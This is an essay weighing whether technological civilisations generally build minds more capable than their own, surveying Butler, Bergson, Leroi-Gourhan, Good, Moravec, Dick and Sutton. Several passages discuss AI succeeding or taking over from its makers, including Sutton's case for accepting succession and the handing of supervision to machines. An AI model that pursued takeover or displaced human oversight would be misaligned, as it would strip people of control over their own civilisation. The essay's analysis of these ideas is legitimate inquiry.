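# Is building minds more capable than one's own a near-universal stage of technological civilisation?

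## What exactly is being claimed?

The claim is that any species that develops technology will, if it lasts long enough, build minds more capable than its own. Philosophers, artificial intelligence (AI) researchers and astronomers who look for life elsewhere have made versions of it since the 1960s, and some now take it for granted. The radio astronomer Garrett (2025) wrote in *Blink and you'll miss it* that it is "reasonable to assume" that any existing extraterrestrial intelligences have already been through such a transition and moved well past it. Vinn (2026) wrote in *Is Technological Civilization the Universal Culmination of Intellectual Evolution* that "presumably" all successful technological civilisations end up creating entities of almost unlimited intellect. Neither spends more than a few lines explaining why.

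The opening sentence makes four claims: a civilisation *can* build minds more capable than its own, some of its members *want* to, it *does* so, and the new minds *take over*. Taking over means that decisions or resources pass to the new minds from the people who made them, which makes these minds successors as well as more capable.

Evidence for one of these can be poor evidence for another. *Notes on Intelligence in the Universe* (1977), a short typescript from the computer files of the AI pioneer John McCarthy, argues that alien intelligence should resemble human intelligence because similar problems call for similar methods. But it says alien motives might be vastly different, since a good deal of human motivation has nothing to do with surviving in a technological culture. If that is right, we could learn a lot from human success at building AI about what aliens could do, but rather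 little about what they would want to do. *Xenology* (Freitas, 1979), a survey of ideas about extraterrestrial life, gives little attention to this difference. It infers ability from the human case ("If we can do it, so can ETs"), then a few paragraphs later finds it probable that many alien races will develop advanced AI. Even that is a much weaker claim than that nearly all of them will.

A civilisation that can build minds more capable than its own, and wants to, also needs the opportunity. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) assumes that someone with the capacity to do something, enough motivation and reasonably favourable circumstances will do it. This is close to a truism, but it is useful because when a civilisation fails to build what it could have built, we can look for the explanation in its motivation or its circumstances.

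*Take over* is a further step. In *The Mind of the Machine* (Playboy, 1968), the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke imagined more capable minds that never take over. The machines exist separately in the deep sea or in orbit, a much smaller human population lives on land that has returned to wilderness, and the two societies "interact continuously but lightly". Clarke saw no reason why this should not be stable for centuries. The computer scientist Richard Sutton, by contrast, argues that people should prepare to be succeeded by machines.

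People also hold the claim with different degrees of confidence. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) sorts those who expect AI to transform society into a strong camp, who think the outcome is inevitable, and a weak camp, who think it is likely. Its example of the strong camp is Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, who relied on accelerating technical progress, an "intelligence explosion" in which machines design better machines, and the human desire for competitive advantage. Its example of the weak camp is the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who made the outcome conditional on present trends continuing and superintelligence being technically feasible, neither of which is guaranteed. Both men were writing only about humans, however, and someone could be very sure that humans will build more capable minds while thinking that this makes them unusual among technological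 civilisations.

### Drives and stages

A drive is a motive or pressure in the members of a civilisation. A stage is a condition that the civilisation passes through, regardless of who caused or opposed it. Either can occur without the other. The wish to escape death is one of the most widespread human wishes, but nobody has escaped it. Hardly anyone wished for nuclear weapons in 1939, yet a secret programme under one government brought the whole world into the nuclear age by 1945. So the motives of a species, whether a
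 general reluctance to have superhuman machines or a universal love of tinkering, are weak evidence of whether its civilisation will build them.

Builders have one structural advantage, since they need to succeed only once, while restraint has to hold everywhere. Chalmers considers a version of this for machines. One greater-than-human AI that strongly valued creating AIs more capable than itself might continue the process after everyone else had lost interest, provided that it came first and other AIs did not hold it back. But a handful of builders still needs chips, electricity and money from a society of millions. That society could stop them fairly easily if it agreed to withhold these resources, though reaching such an agreement would be hard.

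### Terms

A *technological civilisation* is a society whose technology accumulates over generations and has reached at least electronics and radio. *On Bayesian inference considerations and other issues concerning Drake's equation of Astrosociobiology* (2025) makes a rough guess, from human history, that one civilisation in a thousand becomes technological. The claim covers only civilisations that meet this definition, so the other 999 are not counterexamples. An intelligent species that never took up technology would not be a counterexample either. Vinn thinks such species may exist, because if technology makes up for poor memory, dull senses and short lives, then minds without those defects might never need it.

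A *more capable mind* is a system that outperforms its makers across most kinds of mental work. A chess program does not qualify, however well it plays. Chalmers sets a similar bar, more intelligent than the most intelligent human, but notes that some researchers deny that intelligence is a single thing that can be measured across very different systems. He therefore compares particular capacities, such as programming or scientific reasoning, one at a time. The definition here also relies on comparing separate capacities, though people may disagree about how to count the kinds of mental work. It does not require the system to be conscious.

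*Near-universal* means true of at least 95% of the technological civilisations that last long enough to have the chance. The figure is a convention, used because "most" would be too weak for what Garrett and Vinn assume, while a single exception would disprove "all".

*Cultural evolution* is change in what a population knows and does, passed on by learning rather than genes. Singh, Rushikesh and colleagues (2025), in *The Universe Learning Itself*, describe it as a second inheritance system, in which people copy tools, norms and skills, alter them, and drop some of them. They present AI as a late product of this process and leave open whether histories like ours generally lead to AI or ours did so by chance. The main evidence that could help decide is *convergence*, when separate lineages or societies independently arrive at the same trait or invention. We have only one technological civilisation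 to study, so convergence among animals or human societies is the nearest substitute for a second example.

### Where the question comes from

Much of the discussion grew up around two ideas from the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. The Drake equation, named after the astronomer Frank Drake, estimates the number of technological civilisations in the galaxy as a product of seven factors:

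$$N = R_* \times f_p \times n_e \times f_l \times f_i \times f_c \times L$$

These are the rate at which suitable stars form, the fraction with planets, the number of habitable planets per system, the fractions of those on which life, then intelligence, then technology appears, and the average lifetime of a technological civilisation in years (*L*). Garrett takes the first three together as about 0.1 and the next three, optimistically, as about 0.1. Multiplying these gives 0.01 × *L* civilisations, so if civilisations stay detectable for 100 to 200 years, one or two should be detectable now. Biologists tend to put much smaller numbers on life and intelligence. The equation has no factor for building more capable minds, which would happen at some point during *L*. Dick (2003) points out in *Bringing Culture to Cosmos* that the only data point for *L* is humanity's roughly one century of radio.

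The Fermi paradox dates from 1950, when the physicist Enrico Fermi asked where all the other civilisations were if there were so many. In the 1970s and 1980s, Michael Hart and Frank Tipler argued that there are none. A species with space travel could settle the galaxy in a few million years, a short time compared with the galaxy's age, so they reasoned that if aliens existed, they would already be here. Tipler's settlers were self-reproducing machines of roughly human intelligence, so he concluded that their absence ruled out alien machines as well as biological aliens. Garrett concludes instead that machine civilisations may change too fast for anyone to detect them during the few decades in which they use recognisable technology.

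The idea that machines might overtake their makers dates back to at least 1863, when Samuel Butler complained that they were gaining ground. MacGowan and Ordway (1966) extended it to other planets in *Intelligence in the universe*. In a passage that Dick quotes, they write that a biological society that builds very clever machines has to accept being "completely dominated and controlled by automata". They saw just one escape, which was to keep the machines distinctly less intelligent than their makers and to destroy them, or wipe their memories, at regular intervals.

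The claim that such automata *take over* is bold, but it applies only to societies that build them and leaves open how many do. Readers have often taken it for the wider claim that building them is near-universal. The book had little influence. According to Dick, a much more exciting volume by Iosif Shklovskii and Carl Sagan came out in the same year, and the search for extraterrestrial intelligence spent the next four decades looking almost exclusively for biological senders.

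*Toward an Intelligence Beyond Man's*, a *Time* magazine essay from the late 1970s, makes the wider claim in nearly its modern form. It argues that the new species that follows humans will probably be made of silicon, and that because most planets are billions of years older than Earth, whatever lives on them must long ago have passed "the stage we are about to enter". The argument fails because it rests entirely on the planets' age. Their age shows that others have had time to pass through such a stage, but the dispute is over whether the stage exists at all.

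In *Mind Children*, Moravec (1988), a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, supplied a mechanism and predicted that machines would equal humans within forty years. He reasoned that humans already depend on a large and growing body of information kept outside their genes, in nervous systems, libraries and computers, and that machines do more of the work of maintaining it every year. Once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, he argued, culture can continue without people, and the human race is "usurped by its own artificial progeny". He welcomed this and hoped that people would take pride in such descendants.

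Moravec's forecast was about Earth. Extending it to every technological species requires another premise, that cultural evolution works in much the same way everywhere. Dick provided one with the Intelligence Principle, his thesis that the improvement of knowledge and intelligence chiefly drives cultural evolution.

### Five conditions

For a technological civilisation to build more capable minds, five things have to go right (or wrong, depending on one's view of the outcome):

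1. Its tools come to do mental work as well as physical work.
2. General minds prove buildable, up to and past the level of the builders.
3. Some group wants to build them.
4. Nobody stops that group.
5. The civilisation lasts long enough to finish.

Chalmers uses the word "defeater" for anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. He gives a similar list: disinclination, active prevention and disaster, which correspond to a civilisation not wanting to build such minds, being stopped from building them, and not lasting long enough to build them. He thought failures of motivation were the most likely.

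If each of the five conditions holds in 90% of the cases where the earlier ones hold, all five hold in about 59% of cases (0.9⁵). For all five to hold in 95% of cases, each must hold in about 99% of the cases where the earlier ones do. This doesn't require the conditions to be independent, because each percentage already takes the earlier conditions as given.

| Each condition holds in | All five hold in | All except survival hold in |
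|---|---|---|
| 80% of cases | 33% | 41% |
| 90% | 59% | 66% |
| 95% | 77% | 81% |
| 99% | 95% | 96% |

The right-hand column is there because the definition of near-universal already excludes civilisations that die too young to build such minds. On the strict reading, only four conditions can fail, but each must still hold nearly 99% of the time.

Any claim looks improbable once it is split into enough steps, even if each step gets a 90% chance. So it matters what each percentage represents, and the five here represent different kinds of thing. Whether general minds can be built is mostly a question of physics, which is the same everywhere. Chalmers argues that they can: the brain is a machine, people will in time be able to emulate it closely, and a close emulation would behave intelligently. Critics have attacked every step. The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose deny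 that any ordinary computer could do what human minds do, while the philosopher John Searle denies that an emulation would really have a mind. Searle's objection, even if sound, does not affect a definition based on performance. Whoever is right about whether general minds can be built is probably right for the whole galaxy, so a 90% here expresses a person's doubt rather than a forecast that one civilisation in ten will find the thing impossible. A single success anywhere would push the figure close to 100%, leaving aside planets that lack the materials or the energy.

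Unlike the other conditions, wanting to build such minds and not being stopped depend on psychology and politics, which could vary from one species to the next. A figure like 99% seems hardest to justify for these two conditions.

The claim becomes more likely the longer a civilisation lasts, which the simple multiplication doesn't show. Suppose that in any given century there is only a 10% chance that some group wants to build a more capable mind and isn't stopped. Over thirty centuries, the chance that this happens at least once is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. Reluctance that only causes delay is therefore no great obstacle to near-universality among civilisations that last for thousands of years. Lasting restraint would count against the claim, such as a ban or a change of values that drives the chance per century towards zero and keeps it there. Chalmers allows that people might actively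 prevent such AI, but doubts that they could do so indefinitely.

Dick guesses that a civilisation which survives a thousand years beyond its first electronic computers will almost certainly have gone over to artificial intelligence. Over that period, nature is a minor threat. He cites estimates that an impact big enough to bring down civilisation happens about once in 300,000 years, or roughly one chance in 300 per millennium. Self-inflicted disaster is a greater threat. The philosopher John Leslie, whom Dick also cites, gave humanity a 70% chance of lasting five more centuries. If survival has a 70% chance and each of the other conditions has a 99% chance, about 67% of all technological civilisations build more capable minds, compared with 96% of those that last. Both figures could be true at once, so people who cite different ones may not disagree.

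### The only known case

Earth is partway through this stage. As of December 2026, AI systems hold conversations, write software and work in teams of dozens on projects that run for days. They have been better at chess than any human for decades. Mathematics is a newer and more telling case. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI system, Claude, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers that had been open since 1859. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which computers can check every step, and is probably longer than all the Lean code that humans have ever written. Independent mathematicians had confirmed it with several proof checkers by the next day, and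 journals were covering it within three days, including The Innovation Insights in *AI-assisted proof of Riemann Hypothesis passes independent verification* (2026). Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how Claude agents also wrote a fully checkable proof of that theorem in 11 days, a job that mathematicians had expected to take years. Machines therefore already exceed people at proving theorems in some respects, and in speed by a very wide margin. But proof is an unusually favourable kind of mental work for AI, because a computer can check at once whether an answer is right, and the definition of a more capable mind requires exceeding people at most kinds. These results don't show that AI has got that far, and Moravec's forty years end in 2028.

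## Does making tools lead to making minds?

One of the oldest arguments for the claim begins with stone tools. People who make tools hand over to them the jobs their own bodies used to do, first cutting and crushing, then pushing and lifting, and later remembering and calculating. Building a more capable mind would be a late step in this series, and a species that had started the series would need a reason not to finish it. Three writers supplied the main ideas between 1863 and 1907. Only one of them thought the series ended with machines in charge, and he had changed his mind by 1865.

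### Tools as limbs and organs

In *Creative Evolution*, the French philosopher Henri Bergson (1907) defined intelligence, in its original form, as the faculty of making artificial objects, "especially tools to make tools", and of varying them indefinitely. He observed that scholars disagreed about whether anyone had shaped some chipped flints from a quarry at Moulin-Quignon, but nobody doubted that real hatchets meant a human mind. He thought *Homo faber*, the maker, was a more honest name for our species than *Homo sapiens*.

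An insect's tools are parts of its body. They work superbly and repair themselves, but they can hardly change unless the species does. A made tool is clumsier and takes effort to make, but it can take any shape and serve any purpose. Bergson thought the two methods were about evenly matched at first, and that intelligence gained a clear advantage only once toolmakers made machines that build things. He also explained that toolmakers don't stop because each tool that meets an old need creates a new one. A plough, for example, produces a surplus that someone has to store, move and count.

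Samuel Butler's *Canterbury Pieces* (1914), a collection of his writing for a New Zealand newspaper, contains two essays that start from much the same facts and reach opposite conclusions. "Darwin Among the Machines" (1863) treats machines as a new kingdom of life, descended from the lever and shaped by their usefulness to people as animals are shaped by natural selection. Butler observed that machines already helped to make other machines, and that people were daily giving them more of a "self-regulating, self-acting power", which he said would one day serve them as intellect serves us. Humans would become to machines what horses and dogs are to humans, and would live rather well, because the machines would still need someone to build and mend them. At least partly in jest, Butler called for the immediate destruction of every machine.

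"Lucubratio Ebria" (1865) dismisses this view as the mistake of "a previous correspondent", who was Butler himself. It treats machines as extra limbs. A pocket-book holds a man's memory, an umbrella is a kind of detachable organ, and a railway train is a seven-leagued foot that he shares with five hundred others. On this view, better machines make humans better equipped and don't become their rivals. Both essays fit the same history of invention, so that history alone can't show whether tools become our successors.

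Ernst Kapp, a German geographer, developed the idea into a system in 1877. In an extract translated as *Selections from Elements of a Philosophy of Technology* (2018), he takes up a remark from a meeting of the Berlin Philosophical Society that animals have instinct but humans have to invent a way of life, and create themselves in doing so. Kapp called tools "organ projections". The encyclopaedia article *Philosophy of Technology* gives the example of the hammer as an extension of the fist. *Global Vertebral Telegraphy & Neural Neuzeit* quotes him calling the comparison between the telegraph and the nervous system "self-evident".

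The argument that tools lead to minds, and then to better minds than ours, needs something from both Kapp and Bergson, whose theories are hard to combine. *L'esteriorizzazione in Kapp, Bergson e Leroi-Gourhan* (Clarizio, 2023) shows that for Kapp, people unconsciously transfer to their tools relations that already exist in the body, and then come to know themselves by looking at the result. For Bergson, the outcome is open and depends on what happens when life meets matter. Kapp's theory gives the series of projected organs an obvious last member, the brain, which is left over when people have projected all the others. But if technology reflects what people already are, it isn't clear why it should go on improving once it reflects the whole person. Bergson's theory allows indefinite improvement but doesn't specify where it leads.

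### From the chopper to the punched card

The French archaeologist André Leroi-Gourhan (1964) turned the idea into a history in *Gesture and Program*, a chapter of his book *Gesture and Speech*. He called the process *exteriorisation*, the transfer of a bodily or mental function to an object outside the body. He drew on Bergson, and Clarizio argues that he probably also knew of Kapp's theory.

Tools first replaced teeth and nails. Great apes cut with their incisors, crush with their molars and dig with their nails. The earliest toolmakers did the same jobs with a stone chopper and an antler digging stick. Their bones and muscles barely had to change, because apes can already make all the necessary movements. The nervous system did change, and the hand, which had been a tool itself, began to operate other tools.

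Then part of the gesture moved outside the body too. By about 30,000 BC people used a pierced length of antler, probably as a lever for straightening heated bone rods. It changed the force and direction of the hand's movement. By about 13,000 BC they had the spear thrower, a hooked stick that in effect gives the arm another elbow and forearm. Bows, pulleys, millstones and cranes came later.

People next transferred muscle power to animals and machines. Oxen and horses helped only up to a point, because the driver still had plenty to do and adding horses didn't make a cart go faster. A watermill needed a person only to start it, feed it and stop it. Steam removed most of the remaining limits on power in the nineteenth century, but Leroi-Gourhan stresses how much it left to people. A steam-driven machine had speed and pressure regulators but little else resembling a nervous system, so the worker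 who tended it had to do the thinking as well as the manual work.

The order of the movements was harder to hand over to machines. Medieval clockmakers managed it first, using cams, which are shaped wheels that push a lever at set moments. In Jacques de Vaucanson's eighteenth-century automata, each moving part had its own cams, so the machine's memory was spread through its body. Leroi-Gourhan compares this to an earthworm, which has a nerve centre in every segment. To change the performance, the maker had to cut new cams. Joseph Jacquard's loom, from the start of the nineteenth century, kept the pattern on punched cards, separate from the parts that did the weaving, so a weaver could change the pattern by changing only the cards.

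By the early 1960s, electronics had given automatic machines detectors for weight, touch, heat and light, and the machines could correct or suspend their own action in response. Leroi-Gourhan thought that very little now remained to exteriorise. He wrote that machines could already exercise judgement, and that if people also gave them feelings and the means to reproduce, humans could only "withdraw into the paleontological twilight". His is the fullest version of the argument from tools, but he did not accept its conclusion. He went on to rate the chance of machines with brains taking our place as slight, and saw the danger in the humans who would set the machines' controls.

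### Memory and calculation

People began moving mental functions outside the body long before electronics. Korth (2025), in *Tool evolution as a prerequisite for consciousness*, gives the simple example of a diary, whose owner only has to remember to look in it, rather than remember every appointment. Few people can multiply large numbers in their heads, but most can learn to do it by writing down the intermediate results, and pocket calculators can now carry out the whole procedure. Korth argues that the natural sciences as we know them would not exist without such aids.

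People hand over mental work to tools even when the gain is tiny. *The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) cites measurements from Tetris, a computer game in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Rotating a shape 90 degrees in the mind takes about a second, while rotating it on the screen takes about 0.3 seconds, including the time to choose the button. Players often rotate a shape on the screen just to find out whether it will fit. People could automate thought without an overall plan if each small step saved them this much time.

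A calculator carries out a few fixed procedures. A computer carries out any procedure that someone can write down exactly, which extends Jacquard's method from weaving to mental work in general. Language models, the AI systems trained on enormous quantities of text, go further because nobody has to write the procedure down. Training extracts it from what people have already written, including the books in which earlier generations stored their memories. In *Richard Sutton*, an interview Dwarkesh Patel published in 2025, Sutton described these models both as a use of massive computation and as a way of putting in lots of human knowledge. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them.

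### Tools that design tools

Bergson's tools to make tools were things like lathes, and a person had designed every one of them. Sutton told Patel that this is about to change. Plants, animals and people can copy themselves without understanding how they work, and parents make intelligent children without knowing how intelligence works. In what he called the "age of design", people build intelligence that they do understand and can therefore alter at will, and the things they have designed go on to design others. He ranked this as one of four great stages of the universe, after the formation of stars, of planets and of life. (His separate four-part case that AI will succeed us is mainly about power and the lack of any agreed authority over it.)

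Today's AI fits this description only in part. Engineers design a language model's architecture and training process, but its abilities form during training, and its makers can't fully explain how those abilities work. In this respect, language models are more like children than lathes. The other half of Sutton's description, that designed things can themselves design, doesn't require makers to understand what they make. It is also better supported, since AI systems already write software.

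*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, by the statistician I. J. Good (1965), defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity (reprinted in *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*, organism.earth). Since designing machines is one such activity, Good argued, the machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention that people ever needed to make. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century, but no one did.

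Good's argument also has a gap. A machine could be a better designer than any human and still be unable to design anything much better than itself. Suppose its ability is 100 on some scale, and successive generations add 10 points, then 5, then 2.5, with each gain half the last. The total never reaches 120. For an explosion, the gains have to hold steady or grow. Whether they would depends on how hard it becomes to design better minds, which his definition doesn't cover.

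The gap matters little here, because a machine stuck below 120 would still be much more capable than its makers. A more serious difficulty is that the argument assumes that an ultraintelligent machine already exists. It explains what might follow the first more capable mind but can't show that toolmakers will produce one. An earlier version by Good (1962) starts the same way, with people building a machine with the potential of a baby Newton or better, educating it, teaching it how it works and asking it to design a cheaper and larger successor.

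But the argument works with a weaker assumption. A machine that was good at AI research and poor at most other things could help people build a general mind that they could not have built alone. AI research is largely writing programs, running experiments and interpreting the results, and people can hand this work over to machines piece by piece, as they did with cutting and crushing. If ordinary tools can lead gradually to more capable minds, they probably do so in this way.

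### A pattern seen from its end

We can trace the computer back through a line of earlier tools, but that doesn't show that civilisations are bound to build computers. We can also trace the concert piano back through the harpsichord and the harp to the plucked bowstring, and nobody would conclude from this that civilisations are bound to build concert pianos.

The sources of the argument give little support to the idea of a law. Bergson argued that evolution follows no plan, since a plan "closes the future whose form it indicates". He pointed to *Lingula*, a shellfish that has hardly changed since the early Palaeozoic, and to the many lines of descent that halt or turn back. Leroi-Gourhan noted that only a few Eurasian civilisations adopted wind, water and animal power in antiquity, and that mechanical programmes first appeared in one unusual trade, clockmaking. Korth finds it unclear why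 extensive tool evolution happened only in humans.

These points are somewhat weaker because the claim covers only societies that already have electronics and radio. But for the same reason, the long development from stone choppers to steam engines is no evidence for the claim, because every civilisation it covers has already come that far by some route. The claim therefore depends on how likely such civilisations are to get from electronics to a more capable mind.

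The early part of that stretch, from radio to computers, looks easy. The valves that amplify a radio signal can also act as switches, and an electronic computer consists mainly of fast switches. Any society able to build a radio also needs to do calculations, whether to design bridges, track stars or collect taxes. On Earth, electronic computers followed radio by about half a century. Of the five conditions for building more capable minds, the condition that tools come to do mental work is therefore probably the most likely to be met, and an estimate of 99% does not seem too high. There is no completed example anywhere of the later part, from many separate mental tools to one general mind.

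### Tools and agents

A tool does a job when and how its user directs, while an agent chooses its own steps towards a goal and changes course when something goes wrong. A civilisation could build separate devices for arithmetic, navigation and diagnosis without ever building an agent. Between them, its machines might beat people at most kinds of mental work without any single machine doing so. That civilisation would not have built a more capable mind, because such a mind has to be one system.

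The history of exteriorisation doesn't rule this out. It does show that separated functions sometimes come back together. Leroi-Gourhan describes how a hand-weaver could pick out any thread, how early looms sped up the work by reducing it to one repeated movement, and how punched cards then restored the variety of hand-weaving. The table applies the same approach to more machines, showing who or what supplies each part of the work.

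| | Power | Order of steps | Correction of errors | Final goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stone chopper | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| Watermill | Water | Fixed by the mechanism | Person | Person |
| Jacquard loom | Weaver or engine | Cards that a person prepared | Person | Person |
| Electronic factory machine, 1964 | Motors | Programme that a person wrote | Machine | Person |
| AI agents writing a proof, 2026 | Electricity | Agents | Agents and a proof checker | Person |

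Since 1964, machines have begun to work out the order of the steps in a task for themselves, which turns a tool into an agent. People have always set the final goal.

Sutton would object to the bottom row. He regards having a goal as the essence of intelligence, and he told Patel that language models don't have one, because predicting the next word doesn't change the world and the models don't learn from what happens to them in use. Patel replied that a model which had won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad seemed to have the goal of getting the problems right. Sutton agreed that in mathematics a system can have the goal of finding a proof, and that people in some way give it that goal, but he thought the physical world was different because a system has to learn the consequences of its actions there.

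Events since then have weakened Sutton's objection but not removed it. The Claude agents that wrote a checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem pursued one goal for 11 days, which is agency by any practical test. But they did so in mathematics, where he had already made an exception. Their success is weaker evidence that such systems can keep learning in a job where feedback is slow and ambiguous, as it is in most human work.

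### Does a tool extend its user or replace them?

Butler's second thoughts have a modern defence. Clark and Chalmers imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address and goes to 53rd Street. His notebook does for him what memory does for other people, so they argue that he believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, and that the notebook is part of his mind. They rely on four features: he consults the notebook constantly, can get at the information easily, trusts it automatically, and wrote it down because he had accepted it. They are unsure whether belief requires the last of these. In her summary of their view, the philosopher Brie Gertler suggests that a calculator someone always carries and regularly uses could also be part of their mind.

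If this is right, a society that moves its thinking into tools may simply be acquiring larger minds with people at their centre. But the argument about the notebook applies poorly to an AI agent. The agent produces conclusions that its user has never considered, let alone accepted, and a sensible user doesn't trust them automatically. Clark and Chalmers thought that, for most people, even the internet would probably fail several of their tests.

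They also allow that one person can be part of another's mind, as when a basketball coach relied on his wife to remember everyone's name. She was still a complete person, so something can extend another's mind and also be a mind in its own right. The idea of the extended mind therefore doesn't count against the claim that toolmakers will build more capable minds. It is relevant to whether those minds would be successors, because an agent working in a partnership need not take anything over.

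A rough way to tell extension from replacement is to take away the person and see how long the work continues. This reverses the two philosophers' observation that the person's competence drops if we take away the external part of the system. Without Otto, his notebook does nothing, while an unattended watermill runs until the grain gives out, and a team of AI agents may carry on for days and finish the job. The longer the work continues without the user, the less it helps to describe the machine as an extension of the user.

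### Cost and supervision

One reason a civilisation with good narrow tools might still build a general agent is that general systems work out cheaper. If each narrow system costs one unit to develop and a general one costs 500, the general system is cheaper once there are more than 500 jobs to do, even before counting the cost of making the narrow ones work together. The Jacquard loom had the same advantage over the automaton, since new cards cost less than new cams. Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" (2019) offers some support from the history of AI, where general methods that used more computing power repeatedly outperformed methods that relied on built-in human knowledge. Sutton cautioned Patel, though, that this was an observation about seventy years of research and need not hold over the next seventy years.

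Good also guessed that going from a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard to one with that of a baby would multiply the expense many times, but that going on to a baby Newton would add only a small percentage. If he was right, there is no natural place to stop just short of human ability. Narrow machines would still be used alongside general ones for jobs that recur endlessly, as pocket calculators are.

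The other reply is that people become the bottleneck. Suppose a job takes a person 100 hours, and a machine can do all of it except five hours of checking. However fast the machine gets, the job still takes at least five hours, and the only way to shorten it further is to hand over the checking too. The nineteenth-century worker who watched and controlled a steam-driven machine was a bottleneck of this kind until regulators and sensors took over much of the watching.

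The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge and Claude announced in November 2026 shows why people hand supervision over to machines. A person reading one of its 17 million lines every second, without sleeping, would need more than six months to finish, but proof checkers had confirmed all of it by the next day. A proof checker is a narrow tool with no goals of its own, so in this case people could hand over supervision without needing a second mind to watch the first. Most work has no such checker. For medical advice or a plan for a new railway, people either check the work themselves and accept the delay, or rely on the judgement of another general system. Competition between firms or states would make the delay harder to accept.

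Neither reply gives people much reason to hand over the final goal. Stating a goal takes minutes, so automating that step would save almost no time, and a society could in principle delegate everything else. But some goals are stated much more completely than others. A request to prove a particular theorem is complete, but someone who asks a system to run a company well has left most of the goal open, so the system will have to decide what "well" means many times a day.

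## Is greater intelligence the main force in cultural evolution?

The history of tools helps to explain how a civilisation could become able to build more capable minds, but not why nearly every civilisation would build them. In 2003 Steven Dick, a historian of astronomy and former NASA chief historian, proposed a general reason, the Intelligence Principle. He used it to argue that we probably live in a *postbiological* universe, in which most intelligence is artificial.

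### Age, lifetime and culture

Dick argues from three premises: extraterrestrial civilisations could be billions of years old, technological civilisations last well over a century, and in the long run cultural evolution overtakes biological evolution.

Dick bases the premise about age on astronomy. The universe is about 13.7 billion years old, and he assumes that the oldest Sun-like stars formed within its first billion years or so. If intelligence then took five billion years to evolve, roughly as it did on Earth, the first intelligent species could have appeared about 7.5 billion years ago. For our own galaxy, he puts the date at four to five billion years ago. Other astronomers he cites get ages between 1.7 and 8 billion years using different methods. An error of a billion years would hardly matter to the argument, because technology can transform a society in centuries. But these are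 only estimates of when a civilisation could have appeared, and they don't show that any did.

The lifetime of a technological civilisation, *L*, is much harder to estimate. Carl Sagan and Frank Drake usually assumed about a million years, and even some pessimists allowed 10,000. Dick argues that the frequent collapse of civilisations on Earth doesn't mean *L* must be short. Particular societies have fallen, he says, but civilisation as a whole has continued for five thousand years, and he thinks some part of it would survive even a nuclear war without having to start again from the beginning. An *L* of a few thousand years would be enough for his conclusion.

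People have gone from stone tools to spaceflight in about 100,000 years with no change in the capacity of the human brain. Dick infers from this that the future of any long-lived civilisation depends mainly on cultural change. This is persuasive, but rapid cultural change need not lead to greater intelligence. A civilisation could change rapidly for a million years and put most of its effort into religion or gardening. Dick still needs to show that something pushes culture towards greater intelligence in particular.

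### The Intelligence Principle

In his principle, Dick describes the maintenance, improvement and perpetuation of knowledge and intelligence as the central driving force of cultural evolution, and he predicts that "to the extent intelligence can be improved, it will be improved".

His reason is that knowledge gives an advantage, which is why individuals, groups and whole societies seek better education, information and technology. He sees the same pattern among species, since *Homo sapiens* outcompeted other hominids with the help of a larger brain. He concludes that a society with the chance to raise its intelligence through biotechnology, genetic engineering or AI will take it or "fail to do so at its own peril".

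He turns this into a rough timetable. A civilisation less than 100 years past its first electronic computers is still biological. Between 100 and 1,000 years, it may consist of genetically engineered people and mixtures of human and machine. After 1,000 years it is almost certainly postbiological. Earth's first electronic computers date from the 1940s, so on this timetable we enter the mixed stage in the 2040s and leave it in the 2940s. Dick chose these round numbers without a model, by applying forecasts for humanity from Moravec, Tipler and the inventor Ray Kurzweil to all civilisations with a wide margin. Some of those forecasts ran to only a few decades.

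A widely accepted theory of cultural evolution would support this better, but Dick admits that none exists. He describes two broad families of theory. In those that follow the Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer, societies move through definite stages from simple to complex, which most social scientists now consider too simplistic. In Darwinian theories, ideas and practices vary and some spread more than others, but in no particular direction. The more sophisticated Darwinian models use the mathematics of population genetics, and even their inventors say the models can't yet make quantitative predictions. Dick calls his principle a hybrid, with a direction but no fixed stages. In another summary of the argument, he grants that cultural evolution "takes place in many directions" and says he adopts the principle to sort priorities, which makes it a working assumption.

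Dick writes that we can't predict the cultural evolution of our own species even in the near future, yet he is almost certain where a civilisation will be after a thousand years. There is some tension between these claims, though they could be consistent. We can know that a river will reach the sea without being able to predict its eddies because we understand gravity, but we have no comparable theory of culture.

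The phrase about peril also makes the principle weaker than it looks. A society that refuses to build more capable minds and then suffers is consistent with the principle, but it is a counterexample to near-universality because it could have built them and did not. The peril also needs a source. Early humans competed with other hominids, but a civilisation that is alone on its planet and reasonably united has no rivals.

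The comparison with hominids is also awkward because *Homo sapiens* benefited from a larger brain of its own, whereas a society that builds successors may put them in the position of *Homo sapiens* and itself in that of the Neanderthals. Greater intelligence would then still win, as Dick expects, but makers who foresaw this would have no selfish reason to bring it about.

Other writers think that something other than intelligence drives culture. The psychologist Susan Blackmore thinks it is the blind copying of ideas. Lupisella, in *Cosmocultural Evolution*, imagines a "post-intelligent, post-technological universe" driven largely by moral and creative pursuits. He is a NASA engineer who edited a book on culture in the cosmos with Dick, so even people who share Dick's interest in very long timescales disagree about this. Lupisella offers his picture as a suggestion and, like Dick, has no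 tested theory behind it.

### Timescales and the limits of brains

Seth Shostak, an astronomer at the SETI Institute, reaches a similar conclusion without relying on a principle about culture. In *What ET Will Look Like and Why We Should Care* (2009), he argues that a species develops synthetic intelligence shortly after it invents communication technology. Searches of planets suitable for biological life may therefore be looking for what he calls "a very short-lived prey".

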